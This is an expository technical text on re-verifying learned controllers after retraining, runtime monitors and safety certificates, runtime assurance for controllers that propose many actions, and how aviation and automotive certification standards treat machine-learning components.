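In the small braking network from earlier, the agent brakes whenever Q_fast is below Q_brake, which is 0.6. Q_fast never exceeds 0.5, so the agent always brakes. If retraining multiplies Q_fast by 1.1, its highest value becomes 0.55 and the agent still always brakes. If retraining multiplies it by 1.3, the highest value becomes 0.65 and the agent speeds up when x is close to 0 or 1. The agent still always brakes after an update if the update changes the difference between Q_fast and Q_brake by less than the margin of 0.1 for every x.

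### Checking again after every change

The idea of an agent that verifies itself again whenever it learns is older than deep Q-networks. Gordon (2000), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, applied it to agents without neural networks. Each agent follows a plan made of states and transitions and learns by editing that plan. After every edit, the agent checks the plan again. If the check fails, it tries a different edit or repairs the plan.

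In Gordon's main example, two rovers and a lander explore a planet, and a rover must never deliver data to the lander while the lander is transmitting to Earth. If the transmitter breaks, the lander can delete "transmit" from its plan. Gordon proves that deletions never require a new check, whatever property was verified, because a deletion only removes possible action sequences and the original proof covered all those that remain. A plan with no sequences left would also pass, so the agent has to check separately that it can still act.

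Other edits can break a property. If the property requires that something never happen, and the agent adds an action to a transition, the agent only needs to check the new action. Properties that require something to happen eventually are harder to preserve. Suppose the lander must eventually receive data after a rover has collected it. An edit that makes the rover stay where it is can't introduce a forbidden action, but it could leave the lander waiting forever.

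Gordon tested the quick checks on groups of three agents, each with a 45-state plan. For "never" properties, the quick check of an added action took about 2 microseconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for a full check, and was just as accurate. For "eventually" properties, the quick check took 6 microseconds and the full one 48 minutes. This second comparison overstates the quick check's advantage, because the full check found more than 12,000 violations per run on average, while the quick one only accepted or rejected the edit, and half of its predictions were false alarms. Gordon argues that an agent can tolerate false alarms when it can test many other edits in the time one full check takes.

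These shortcuts don't work for neural networks. A single training step changes the action values in many situations, so it may remove FASTER in some and add it in others. The new network has to be analysed before the step can be classified as a deletion.

### Reusing an earlier network proof

A verifier can still save work by starting from its previous analysis. For the braking network, splitting the input range at 0.5 worked best, and a verifier that tried 0.3 first needed more steps. A verifier that stores the 0.5 split can try it first on the retrained network. With Q_fast multiplied by 1.1, the bounds on both halves put Q_fast at least 0.05 below Q_brake, so the same split is enough to prove the property again. The verifier recalculates every bound with the new weights, so the new proof doesn't depend on the old one.

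*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) describes a tool, IVAN, that reuses branching decisions in this way. On average it was 2.4 times as fast as starting from scratch, and at best 43 times as fast. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reuses the cases that a constraint solver has already examined. If the old network had a counterexample, the solver first looks for one in which the same units are active. If the old network was safe, the solver tries to reuse the proof for each case. The larger the update, the less the solver can reuse, and after a large one it may even do more work than if it had started from scratch.

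Engineers may also check several properties of a network that hasn't changed. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses the combinations of on and off units that the solver has already ruled out. For example, if a combination can't produce FASTER at any gap up to 40 metres, it can't do so at any gap up to 30 metres either. This saves time when engineers adjust a property, but combinations that were ruled out may become possible once the weights change.

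These gains are too small for a controller that learns as it drives. Prebet and colleagues' check of the single-lane highway network took 3.6 hours. Even 2.4 times as fast, it would take an hour and a half, but a deep Q-network in training may change its weights after every decision. Engineers could let a frozen copy drive while a second copy learns, and install the second copy only if it passes verification. The car would then benefit from new experience after a delay.

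### Checking a certificate during operation

Another way to save time is to check only the states that the system is about to reach. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, do this for certificates. A certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state, such that certain conditions on the numbers prove a property of the system. For safety, engineers use a barrier function B, which has to meet three conditions:

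1. B is zero or positive in every starting state.
2. B is negative in every unsafe state.
3. Wherever B is zero or positive, its rate of change plus α(B) is at least zero, where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

The third condition lets B fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative.

Suppose the simple car, which must never reach position zero, starts at 2 metres or more. Let B = p − 1, where p is the position, and let α(B) = B. B is at least 1 at the start and −1 at position zero. The rate of change of B is the velocity v, so the third condition is v + p − 1 ≥ 0. At 3 metres, the car may approach zero at up to 2 metres per second, and at 1 metre it must not move any closer.

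A controller that outputs v = −0.5(p − 1) meets this condition at every position from 1 metre upwards. A retrained controller might instead approach at a constant 0.5 metres per second. It would meet the condition at 3 metres but violate it below 1.5 metres, and would eventually reach position zero. The same function B would therefore no longer certify the system.

For more complicated systems, engineers often train a neural network to serve as B, so the certificate can be wrong too. Checking it everywhere takes a lot of computation. A grid with 100 points along each of six dimensions has 10¹² points, while checking along the path of one drive takes only about 100.

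The system's path isn't known in advance, so Henzinger and colleagues' monitor uses a model of the system and limits on the controller's commands to compute a region containing every path the system could take in the next few seconds. If the region contains no unsafe states, no further checks are needed. Otherwise, the monitor looks for the boundary where B is zero and checks the certificate's conditions there. Each piece of the boundary corresponds to one combination of on and off units, so the conditions are linear and quick to check. If any piece fails, the monitor issues a warning or starts a fallback.

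The prediction has to allow for the monitor's delay. If the monitor observes the system every 0.1 seconds and the fallback needs 3 seconds' warning, each check has to cover 3.2 seconds, because one interval passes while the check runs and another before the next result is ready. Henzinger and colleagues prove that a positive result is then reliable, as long as the predicted region contains the system's actual path and every check finishes within its interval.

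They tested the monitor on a simulated satellite that approaches another one and makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. They used four certificate networks and 323 runs from random starting states:

| Certificate network | Full check in advance | Warnings, looking 4 s ahead | Looking 12 s ahead | Looking 20 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 units | valid, 50 s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 units | valid, 253 s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
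| 8 layers of 16 units | no result after 2 hours | 5 | 63 | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 units | invalid, 6 s | 5 | 68 | 181 |

The full check couldn't settle whether the third certificate was valid, but the monitor found violations. A warning means that the certificate fails somewhere in the predicted region, not that the satellite would have crashed. That region grows as the monitor predicts further ahead. Most runs with the two faulty certificates produced no warning when the monitor predicted 4 seconds ahead, so even an invalid certificate can be good enough for part of a system's operation.

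The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, which is well within a 100-millisecond interval. But the proof requires even the slowest check to finish in time, and an average doesn't establish that. Henzinger and colleagues also warn that checks take longer near the certificate's boundary, and that a system already close to it may not have time to recover.

The monitor doesn't need access to the controller, so engineers could keep the same monitor after updating the controller. But whether a certificate is valid depends on the controller's commands, as the simple car shows. If the monitor uses only the limits on those commands, a guarantee for every possible replacement has to cover every command within the limits.

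### Monitoring the learning itself

A monitor can also track how far a controller's training has progressed. *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho, 2023) proposes ways to check whether the agent has seen enough of its environment, how far its policy is from the best one, and how long it will take to evaluate a new policy.

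One example is an invented system that assigns a police car to one of three areas for each of six hourly shifts. This gives 18 states with three actions each. The monitor records every transition and reward, and uses them to estimate the value of each state and the likely error in that estimate. It reports that the agent has explored enough once the error is within a few per cent in every state. Until the agent has tried all 54 combinations of state and action, the monitor can't calculate the error and reports "unverified".

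To check how good the current policy is, the monitor uses part of the data to find a policy that looks optimal, and fresh data to estimate that policy's value. It then compares this value with the current policy's. In the example, the current policy must achieve at least 50% of the best value at the lower end of the uncertainty range and 70% at the upper end.

The monitor estimates the learning time from how fast the values settle. With the example's settings, each round of updates shrinks the remaining change to 62.5% of its previous size. The change starts at 6 at most and has to fall below 0.05, which takes just over ten rounds. The patrol's fixed schedule returns it to each state every six shifts, so the monitor predicts 62 shifts. In a simulation, about 30 shifts were enough. The prediction is meant to be cautious, but it relies on ten visits to each state being as good as ten full rounds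 of updates, which isn't always true.

These checks measure learning rather than safety, since an agent could very accurately estimate the value of a policy that sometimes crashes. Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho also say that the method doesn't yet cover deep reinforcement learning, which typically uses continuous states.

A more ambitious proposal is to make verification part of training. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) argues that the usual practice of verifying after training is brittle when goals and surroundings keep changing. Instead, the agent would learn a model of its environment along with its policy, and track how far that model can be trusted. For example, a warehouse robot might discover a shortcut that its model predicts is safe. If the robot has rarely been there, forklifts may use the route without appearing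 in the model, so the verifier should mark the shortcut as uncertified.

Delgrange would build partly on safe policy improvement, an existing method that keeps every model consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement in all of them. This guards against updates that look good only because there is little data. But the method needs a lot of data and works mainly for small problems with a fixed data set. Delgrange's paper is a research agenda and reports no tests of the combined system.

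### When the controller can try again

The control envelopes and shields described earlier avoid re-verification by checking the controller's actions. Their guarantees don't depend on the controller's weights, so they should still hold after an update. This is less certain when the check can make mistakes, because the controller may propose another action after each rejection, giving the check more chances to accept an unsafe one.

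*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines this case. The September preprint is a draft labelled version 0.5, and it contains proofs but no experiments.

Suppose a test wrongly admits each unsafe action with probability 0.05. The controller proposes ten unsafe actions in turn, and the car carries out the first one that passes. If the errors are independent, the test rejects all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the car carries out an unsafe action with probability of about 0.40. With fifty unsafe proposals, that probability is about 0.92.

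The controller doesn't have to be hostile for this to happen. A planner that generates many candidates and keeps trying until one passes will do the same thing. How much the risk grows depends on how the errors are related:

| Unsafe proposals | Same error for all | Independent errors | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 25% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 100% |

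In the worst case, the test never makes two errors at the same time, so the separate risks add up. Engineers could make the test stricter to compensate. If the controller can make at most ten proposals, limiting the risk of error to 0.5% per proposal keeps the total risk at or below 5%, however the errors are related. But a retrained controller might make a thousand proposals, so the limit per proposal depends on which controller is installed.

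### Certifying a set of actions

Wan and colleagues address this problem by certifying a whole set of actions before considering any proposal. The certification is wrong if the set contains even one unsafe action. If the probability of such an error is at most 5%, so is the probability that the car carries out an unsafe proposal, however many proposals the controller makes.

You can build such a set by working out which states the system could be in and admitting only actions that are safe in all of them. Suppose the highway agent and the car ahead are both travelling at 20 metres per second, and the sensor shows a gap of between 45 and 55 metres. With the values used earlier, Prebet and colleagues' envelope allows IDLE above 25 metres and FASTER above 50. FASTER is safe at 55 metres but not at 45, so the certified set contains only SLOWER and IDLE. An unsafe action can get into the set only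 if the true gap is outside the 45 to 55 metre range, and further proposals don't make that more likely.

The range has to be right for all the measurements together. On a single lane, the agent observes ten positions and speeds. If each has its own 95% range and the errors are independent, all ten ranges are right only about 60% of the time.

Wan and colleagues' first theorem has two parts. The first concerns a single decision and says that the following two probabilities are equal:

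- the probability that the worst possible controller gets an unsafe proposal carried out
- the probability that the certified set contains an unsafe action

Here "unsafe" means that the action could break the safety rule or leave the fallback unable to take over. The proof uses a controller that knows the true state and so can pick an unsafe action whenever the set contains one. If the set contains none, no controller can have an unsafe proposal accepted. Certifying the whole set is therefore necessary and sufficient for a limit on unsafe proposals that holds for every controller.

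The second part covers a whole period of operation. The probability of breaking the safety rule is at most the sum of the failure probabilities for the separate decisions, plus η, the probability that the proof about the system and its fallback doesn't hold. The theorem relies on three main assumptions:

- Every action reaches the motors and brakes through the check, which replaces any action outside the set with the fallback.
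- Engineers have certified in advance that the system stays safe if it uses only safe proposals and, when needed, the fallback.
- The check doesn't trust unverified claims from the controller.

Under these assumptions, the limit holds even if someone replaces the controller during a drive or the controller is still learning. Engineers wouldn't need a new safety argument for each version, although a regulator might still ask for one. Wan and colleagues don't claim that a system needs a certified set to be safe, because an action that nobody can certify doesn't always cause an accident.

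Adding up the risks of separate decisions soon gives a limit too high to be useful. With a 0.1% risk per decision and one decision per second, the limit is 6% after a minute and passes 100% in under 17 minutes. Wan and colleagues therefore also give a version based on Γ, the probability that the true state is ever outside the estimated range during the whole drive. If the check selects actions by a fixed calculation, it adds no risk, and the total risk is at most Γ + η. With Γ at 1% and η at 0.5%, the limit for the drive is 1.5%. The hard part is showing that Γ is this small for a long drive.

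### States that look the same

The theorem doesn't show that a useful check exists. A check that always returns an empty set never accepts an unsafe proposal, but it leaves the fallback in control all the time. Wan and colleagues' second theorem shows when a check can't do much better than this.

The agent can receive identical observations in two different situations on the three-lane highway. In the first, its lane is clear and FASTER is safe. In the second, FASTER is unsafe because a stationary car is ahead, but the agent doesn't observe that car because the four closest cars are all in other lanes. If the check admits FASTER 90% of the time in the first situation, it also admits FASTER 90% of the time in the second.

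The general result is

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

Here ᾱ is the highest allowed probability that the certified set contains an unsafe action in the dangerous state, and β is the highest allowed probability that the check refuses the useful action in the safe state. δ measures how well the observations separate the two states. It is the largest difference, over all sets of observations, between a set's probability in one state and its probability in the other. It is 0 if the states always look the same and 1 if the agent can always tell them apart.

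In the safe state, the check admits the action with probability at least 1 − β. In the dangerous state, the observations can reduce this probability by at most δ, so it is still at least 1 − β − δ. It also may not exceed ᾱ, so 1 − β − δ ≤ ᾱ, which gives the inequality. For example, suppose a better sensor raises δ from 0 to 0.6, and engineers accept a 5% risk (ᾱ = 0.05). Then β is at least 0.35, so the check can admit FASTER on a clear road at most 65% of the time.

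More measurements help only if they contain some information about the difference between the states. Repeated readings from the same four cars will never reveal the fifth. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that control theorists already knew the result for states that look exactly the same. They add the case where the observations only partly separate the states.

The theorem still allows such a car to drive safely without having to decide during the drive which situation is the real one. Engineers may be able to prove in advance that the dangerous state can't occur, for example on a test track with no other vehicles. The car can also choose an action that is safe in both situations, such as SLOWER, or switch to the fallback if there is no such action.

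### What the assumptions demand of a real car

The requirement that every action pass through the check applies to the whole vehicle. If a remote-control feature or diagnostic tool can operate the brakes without going through the check, the guarantee doesn't cover those commands. The theorem also assumes a single check. A car with one check for steering and another for braking would need a new risk calculation, because whether a lane change is safe depends on the speed.

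The fallback has to work in every state from which the car may need it. The supplied highway agents would not meet this requirement, because their SLOWER action can leave the car speeding up. Changing the brakes or tyres could also invalidate the certificate, even if the network stays the same. Only the controller can be replaced freely, not the sensors, the check or the fallback.

A check can easily end up depending on the controller's own claims. A controller may safely suggest which actions to consider, since this can only shrink the certified set. But if the check is less strict when the controller reports high confidence, a new version that always reports high confidence will always get the less strict check. Bansal and colleagues' safety component also relies on the network it checks, using its estimate of where the lanes are. A retrained network may estimate them differently, so engineers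 would have to re-examine that part of the safety argument after each update.

Less obviously, the guarantee can also depend on the old controller through the data used to measure sensor errors. Suppose the range of distances the sensor reports contained the true gap 99% of the time in drives where the old controller stayed at least 50 metres behind other cars. If a new controller often follows at 15 metres, the sensor may make different errors there, and the 99% figure no longer applies. Wan and colleagues therefore require error limits that hold whichever controller is driving. A fixed maximum sensor error meets this requirement if engineers can justify it for every situation the new controller might create.

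## What evidence do certification rules accept?

A public authority has to accept the evidence for a new aircraft system before it can enter service, so a proof that satisfies the engineers who built a controller may not be enough. Pagetti (2023) defines certification as the evaluation of an argument that a system complies with the regulations, and notes that the accepted way to comply is to follow mature standards. The usual standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which dates from 2011.

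### Requirements, tests and coverage

DO-178C requires more evidence for software whose failure could cause more harm. Engineers give software a level from A to E according to that harm. Level A covers failures that could destroy the aircraft, level D covers minor ones, and level E covers failures with no effect on safety.

Much of the evidence links requirements to code and tests. Developers have to connect the software's behaviour to documented requirements and show through testing that it meets each one, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. In the hand-written braking rule from earlier, the first branch implements the requirement "brake if the car ahead is closer than 40 metres", and tests at 20 and 39 metres check that branch.

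Engineers also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code their tests ran. At level C, the tests have to run every statement. At level B, they also have to produce both outcomes of every decision. At level A, they also have to show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. Level D requires no coverage measurement.

Coverage helps engineers find code that doesn't implement any requirement. Suppose a programmer adds a branch to the braking rule that returns FASTER between 30 and 31 metres. Tests at 20, 39, 50 and 80 metres would all pass, but the coverage report would show that the new branch never ran, and someone would have to justify or delete it.

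Inference code gives no such warning. Here is a small network written as an ordinary program:

```
for each unit i:
    s = w[i]*distance + b[i]
    if s > 0: h[i] = s
    else:     h[i] = 0
for each action a:
    q[a] = c[a] + sum of v[a][i]*h[i]
if q[SLOWER] > q[FASTER]: return SLOWER
else:                     return FASTER
```

Suppose the weights are those of the tiny braking network from earlier, with the three extra units that make it accelerate at 30.5 metres. An engineer tests it at 20 and 60 metres:

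| | Test at 20 m | Test at 60 m | Untested: 30.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking unit | on | off | on |
| Extra unit, starts at 30 m | off | on | on |
| Extra unit, starts at 30.5 m | off | on | off |
| Extra unit, starts at 31 m | off | on | off |
| Action | SLOWER | FASTER | FASTER |

Both tests give the right action. Together they run every statement and produce both outcomes of every decision, and since each decision has only one condition, they also meet the level A criterion. The fault at 30.5 metres is in the weights rather than in an extra branch of the code, so the coverage report does not show it. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that even a single test case can be enough for 100% coverage, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree.

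Testers can instead measure coverage of the network's units, but the two tests also achieve full coverage by this measure, because they switch every unit both on and off, and they still miss the fault. Testing every combination of on and off would probably expose it, but the single-lane highway network has far too many combinations to test. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) also consider neural coverage limited evidence of a whole system's safety in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*.

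### The proposed rules for learned components

Standards bodies have therefore started to write separate rules for the data and the trained model. These are the main documents:

| Document | Date and status | What engineers verify | Learning in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | March 2024, guidance | Data, training process, trained model, and the model as installed | No |
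| FAA Roadmap for AI Safety Assurance | 2024, strategy | Mainly the deployed model, and whether the data cover its inputs | Not in the first approvals |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft of August 2025 | Data, trained model and its implementation, with DO-178C still covering the code | No |
| ASTM F3269 | 2021, published standard | Run-time check, fallback and the inputs they use | The design does not rule it out |
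| ISO/PAS 8800, for road vehicles | December 2024, published specification | Data, trained model and the AI system in the vehicle | Engineers re-evaluate changed models |

The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, calls its approach to certifying machine-learning systems "learning assurance". Engineers have to show that their data suit the conditions in which the system will operate, test the model on independent data, and give a numerical bound on how well it generalises to new inputs. They also have to show that converting the model for the aircraft's computer doesn't make it perform worse.

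Testing alone can't show that the most serious failures are rare enough. The usual target for failures that would destroy an airliner is less than one per billion flight hours. By the 3/n formula, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to support that figure.

EASA will not initially accept machine learning in software at levels A and B. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute this to limited operational experience and a lack of accepted assurance methods. Issue 2 also focuses on offline supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. The highway agent learned from rewards, so it falls largely outside this guidance.

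In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue that adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no human present. The consultation ended on 12 August. Binding rules are further away. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025, and comments closed in March 2026. EASA had not yet responded to the comments by 10 September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal is due to adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

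Europe and the United States could eventually share ARP6983 / ED-324, a standard that the engineering bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing together. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a first issue limited to supervised models that don't change in operation, at level C or below, and leaves reinforcement learning to a second issue. The committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, though an earlier copy of EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gave a target of 31 December 2026. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, so the final text may differ from the draft.

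The FAA objects that this draft concentrates on how engineers develop the model instead of on the model they deploy. It wants requirements and evidence for properties of the deployed model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. The highway results support this concern. Prebet and colleagues improved their training and got a clean test record, but the network still failed verification. Evidence about the data also matters, because a measured error rate applies only to inputs like those in the test set.

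ISO/PAS 8800 supplements existing car safety standards. Manufacturers who follow it must provide a safety argument about the AI system. It also covers monitoring after the car is on the road.

### A network that suggests cruising altitudes

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a network that went through part of this process with the FAA. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, built a small neural network that suggests the best cruising altitude to pilots. It replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins deliberately chose a low-risk function, which is classified as level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion.

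Collins gave the FAA three kinds of evidence:

- a description of the network, its intended use and the conditions in which it should operate
- an account of the training data, the training procedure and the tools
- test results on the network's accuracy, its reliability and whether its advice met the function's criteria

The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing regulations, and recorded the agreement in an approved "issue paper", a document the FAA uses for cases its standard rules don't cover. The fact that the network was only one part of a larger system did not loosen the requirements it had to meet. Cofer works for Collins, so this account comes partly from the applicant, and it gives no error rates.

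Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* quotes a participant called Ford, who outlined the Collins project and sees no need to "reinvent assurance". He argues that engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it uses a neural network. His argument is convincing for cruising altitudes, because the older algorithm can presumably supply a reference answer for any input, so engineers can generate as many test cases as they like. Level D also doesn't require coverage. The highway agent has no such reference algorithm, and nobody reviews its decisions before the car carries them out.

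The Collins project therefore shows that the FAA can accept evidence about a neural network, but not that it would accept a learned controller that acts by itself. Evidence about such controllers comes mainly from research. Cofer (2023) presents an analysis, made with the verifier Marabou, of a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The analysis confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another aircraft less than 2,750 metres away that is flying in the same direction, but it also found that the aircraft doesn't turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance.

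Mandal and colleagues, who include researchers from GE Aerospace and the US Air Force Research Laboratory, proved that their simplified docking controller eventually brings the spacecraft to its target. They used k-induction, which considers k consecutive decisions from an arbitrary state rather than one starting point. For example, if the distance to the target always shrinks by at least a fixed amount within k decisions, the spacecraft must eventually arrive. They used a different method, based on certificates, to obtain a provably safe controller, and several other methods failed on the same task. Neither proof covers the real spacecraft's sensors and thrusters, so a regulator would also need evidence about those.

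### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with one main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. NASA (2024) adds that the main claim must follow from the component's properties and the assumptions about its surroundings, and that engineers should state how much assurance they are claiming.

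Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS, a method for building safety arguments about machine learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning, using the example of a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding. The argument develops in repeated rounds, which suits engineers who find a failure, change the training and test again.

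For a highway car with a run-time check, the main claim might be that the car never hits the car ahead during a drive. An invented assurance case could divide it like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Share of drives in which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Actions inside the envelope prevent a crash | Machine-checked proof | 0, if the claims below hold |
| The check blocks every other action | Proof about the check's code, review of all connections to the brakes | 0, if the review found every connection |
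| The sensors measure the gap within the stated range | Sensor tests | 0.10% |
| SLOWER brakes at least as hard as assumed | Brake tests | 0.05% |
| Other cars stay within the traffic model | Road recordings, monitoring | 0.20% |

The main claim fails only if at least one of the smaller claims fails, so it fails on at most 0.10% + 0.05% + 0.20% = 0.35% of drives. This holds even if the failures are related. More proofs about the envelope would not lower this limit, because all the remaining risk comes from the sensors, brakes and traffic.

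The claim about braking is false for the supplied highway agents, because their SLOWER action can speed the car up. An assurance case exposes such a fault only if someone thinks to include the claim. If the engineers had assumed that SLOWER brakes, the argument would have looked complete without that claim. Reviewers therefore need to look for missing claims as well as check the evidence for those listed.

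### Updates after approval

For its first approvals, the FAA accepts only "learned" models, which stay fixed once deployed, and not "learning" models, which continue to change. SAE International and EUROCAE similarly treat a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or not. If a car adjusted its model's weights every night, each update would produce a different, unapproved model.

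Engineers can still retrain a model on the ground and submit the new version. The assurance case helps them find the evidence they need to replace. If only the highway network's weights change, they have to repeat the tests and proofs about its decisions and check that the sensor tests still apply. The proofs about the envelope and the inference code remain valid.

EASA requires an impact analysis after any change to the computer that runs the model or to the development environment, even if the weights stay the same. The earlier certification doesn't automatically carry over. This is reasonable, since the order in which a computer adds numbers can change a network's output.

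The need for evidence continues after approval. EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. For the highway car, engineers could record how often the check replaces an action. A sudden rise might mean that the traffic has changed or a sensor is failing.

### Is it enough to certify the run-time check?

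Certifying only the run-time check and the fallback would be much simpler. ASTM F3269 takes this approach for aircraft, arranging a monitor and a fallback as in the Simplex architecture. Both are conventional software, so DO-178C's requirements, tests and coverage are meaningful for them. Wan and colleagues' theorem supports this approach, because its guarantee holds for any controller that can act only through the check.

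The industry has had doubts about how widely this approach can be applied. In one project, the aerospace research cooperative AVSI listed basic questions about certification, including whether such monitors can work for all machine learning. The main objection is that safety then depends entirely on the monitor's sensors, environment model and fallback.

If engineers want a guarantee that holds for every controller, the check on the controller's actions has to meet the safety target by itself, because they can't rely on unsafe proposals being rare. Suppose a controller proposes an unsafe action once every 100 hours, and the check misses one unsafe proposal in 10,000. If these errors are independent, an unsafe action gets through once every million hours. If a replacement controller proposed an unsafe action every second, the same check would let one through about every three hours.

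The errors may not be independent either. If the controller and the check use the same radar, one fault can hide the car ahead from both, so the controller speeds up and the check allows it. If this happens once every 10,000 hours, unsafe actions get through at least 100 times as often as first calculated. A second sensor of a different type would reduce this risk, but engineers would have to certify it too.

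Zheng and colleagues favour a verified fallback controller and a run-time monitor, but warn that sensor noise and uncertainty carry over into the description of the world that these components use. They propose that a perception component should report "unknown" when its result would be unreliable, so that the monitor can switch to the fallback. But if 1% of decisions are "unknown", a car that makes one decision per second will switch to its fallback every 100 seconds on average. Braking that often on a highway is itself dangerous, because a driver behind may not react in time.

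A network with a run-time check may still need to be certified. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA doesn't lower the assurance level of a machine-learning component just because it belongs to a larger system. Some evidence about the network is useful even if the rules don't require it, since a poor controller would leave the fallback in control most of the time.

Certifying only the check makes the most sense when checking an action is much easier than choosing one. The check for a drone that must stay inside a fixed area needs a reliable position, a map of the boundary and a safe way to turn back or land, however complicated the drone's mission is. But a highway car's check has to detect every vehicle that matters and predict how hard each could brake. This requires much of the perception that led engineers to use machine learning, so certifying the check may mean certifying another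 learned component.
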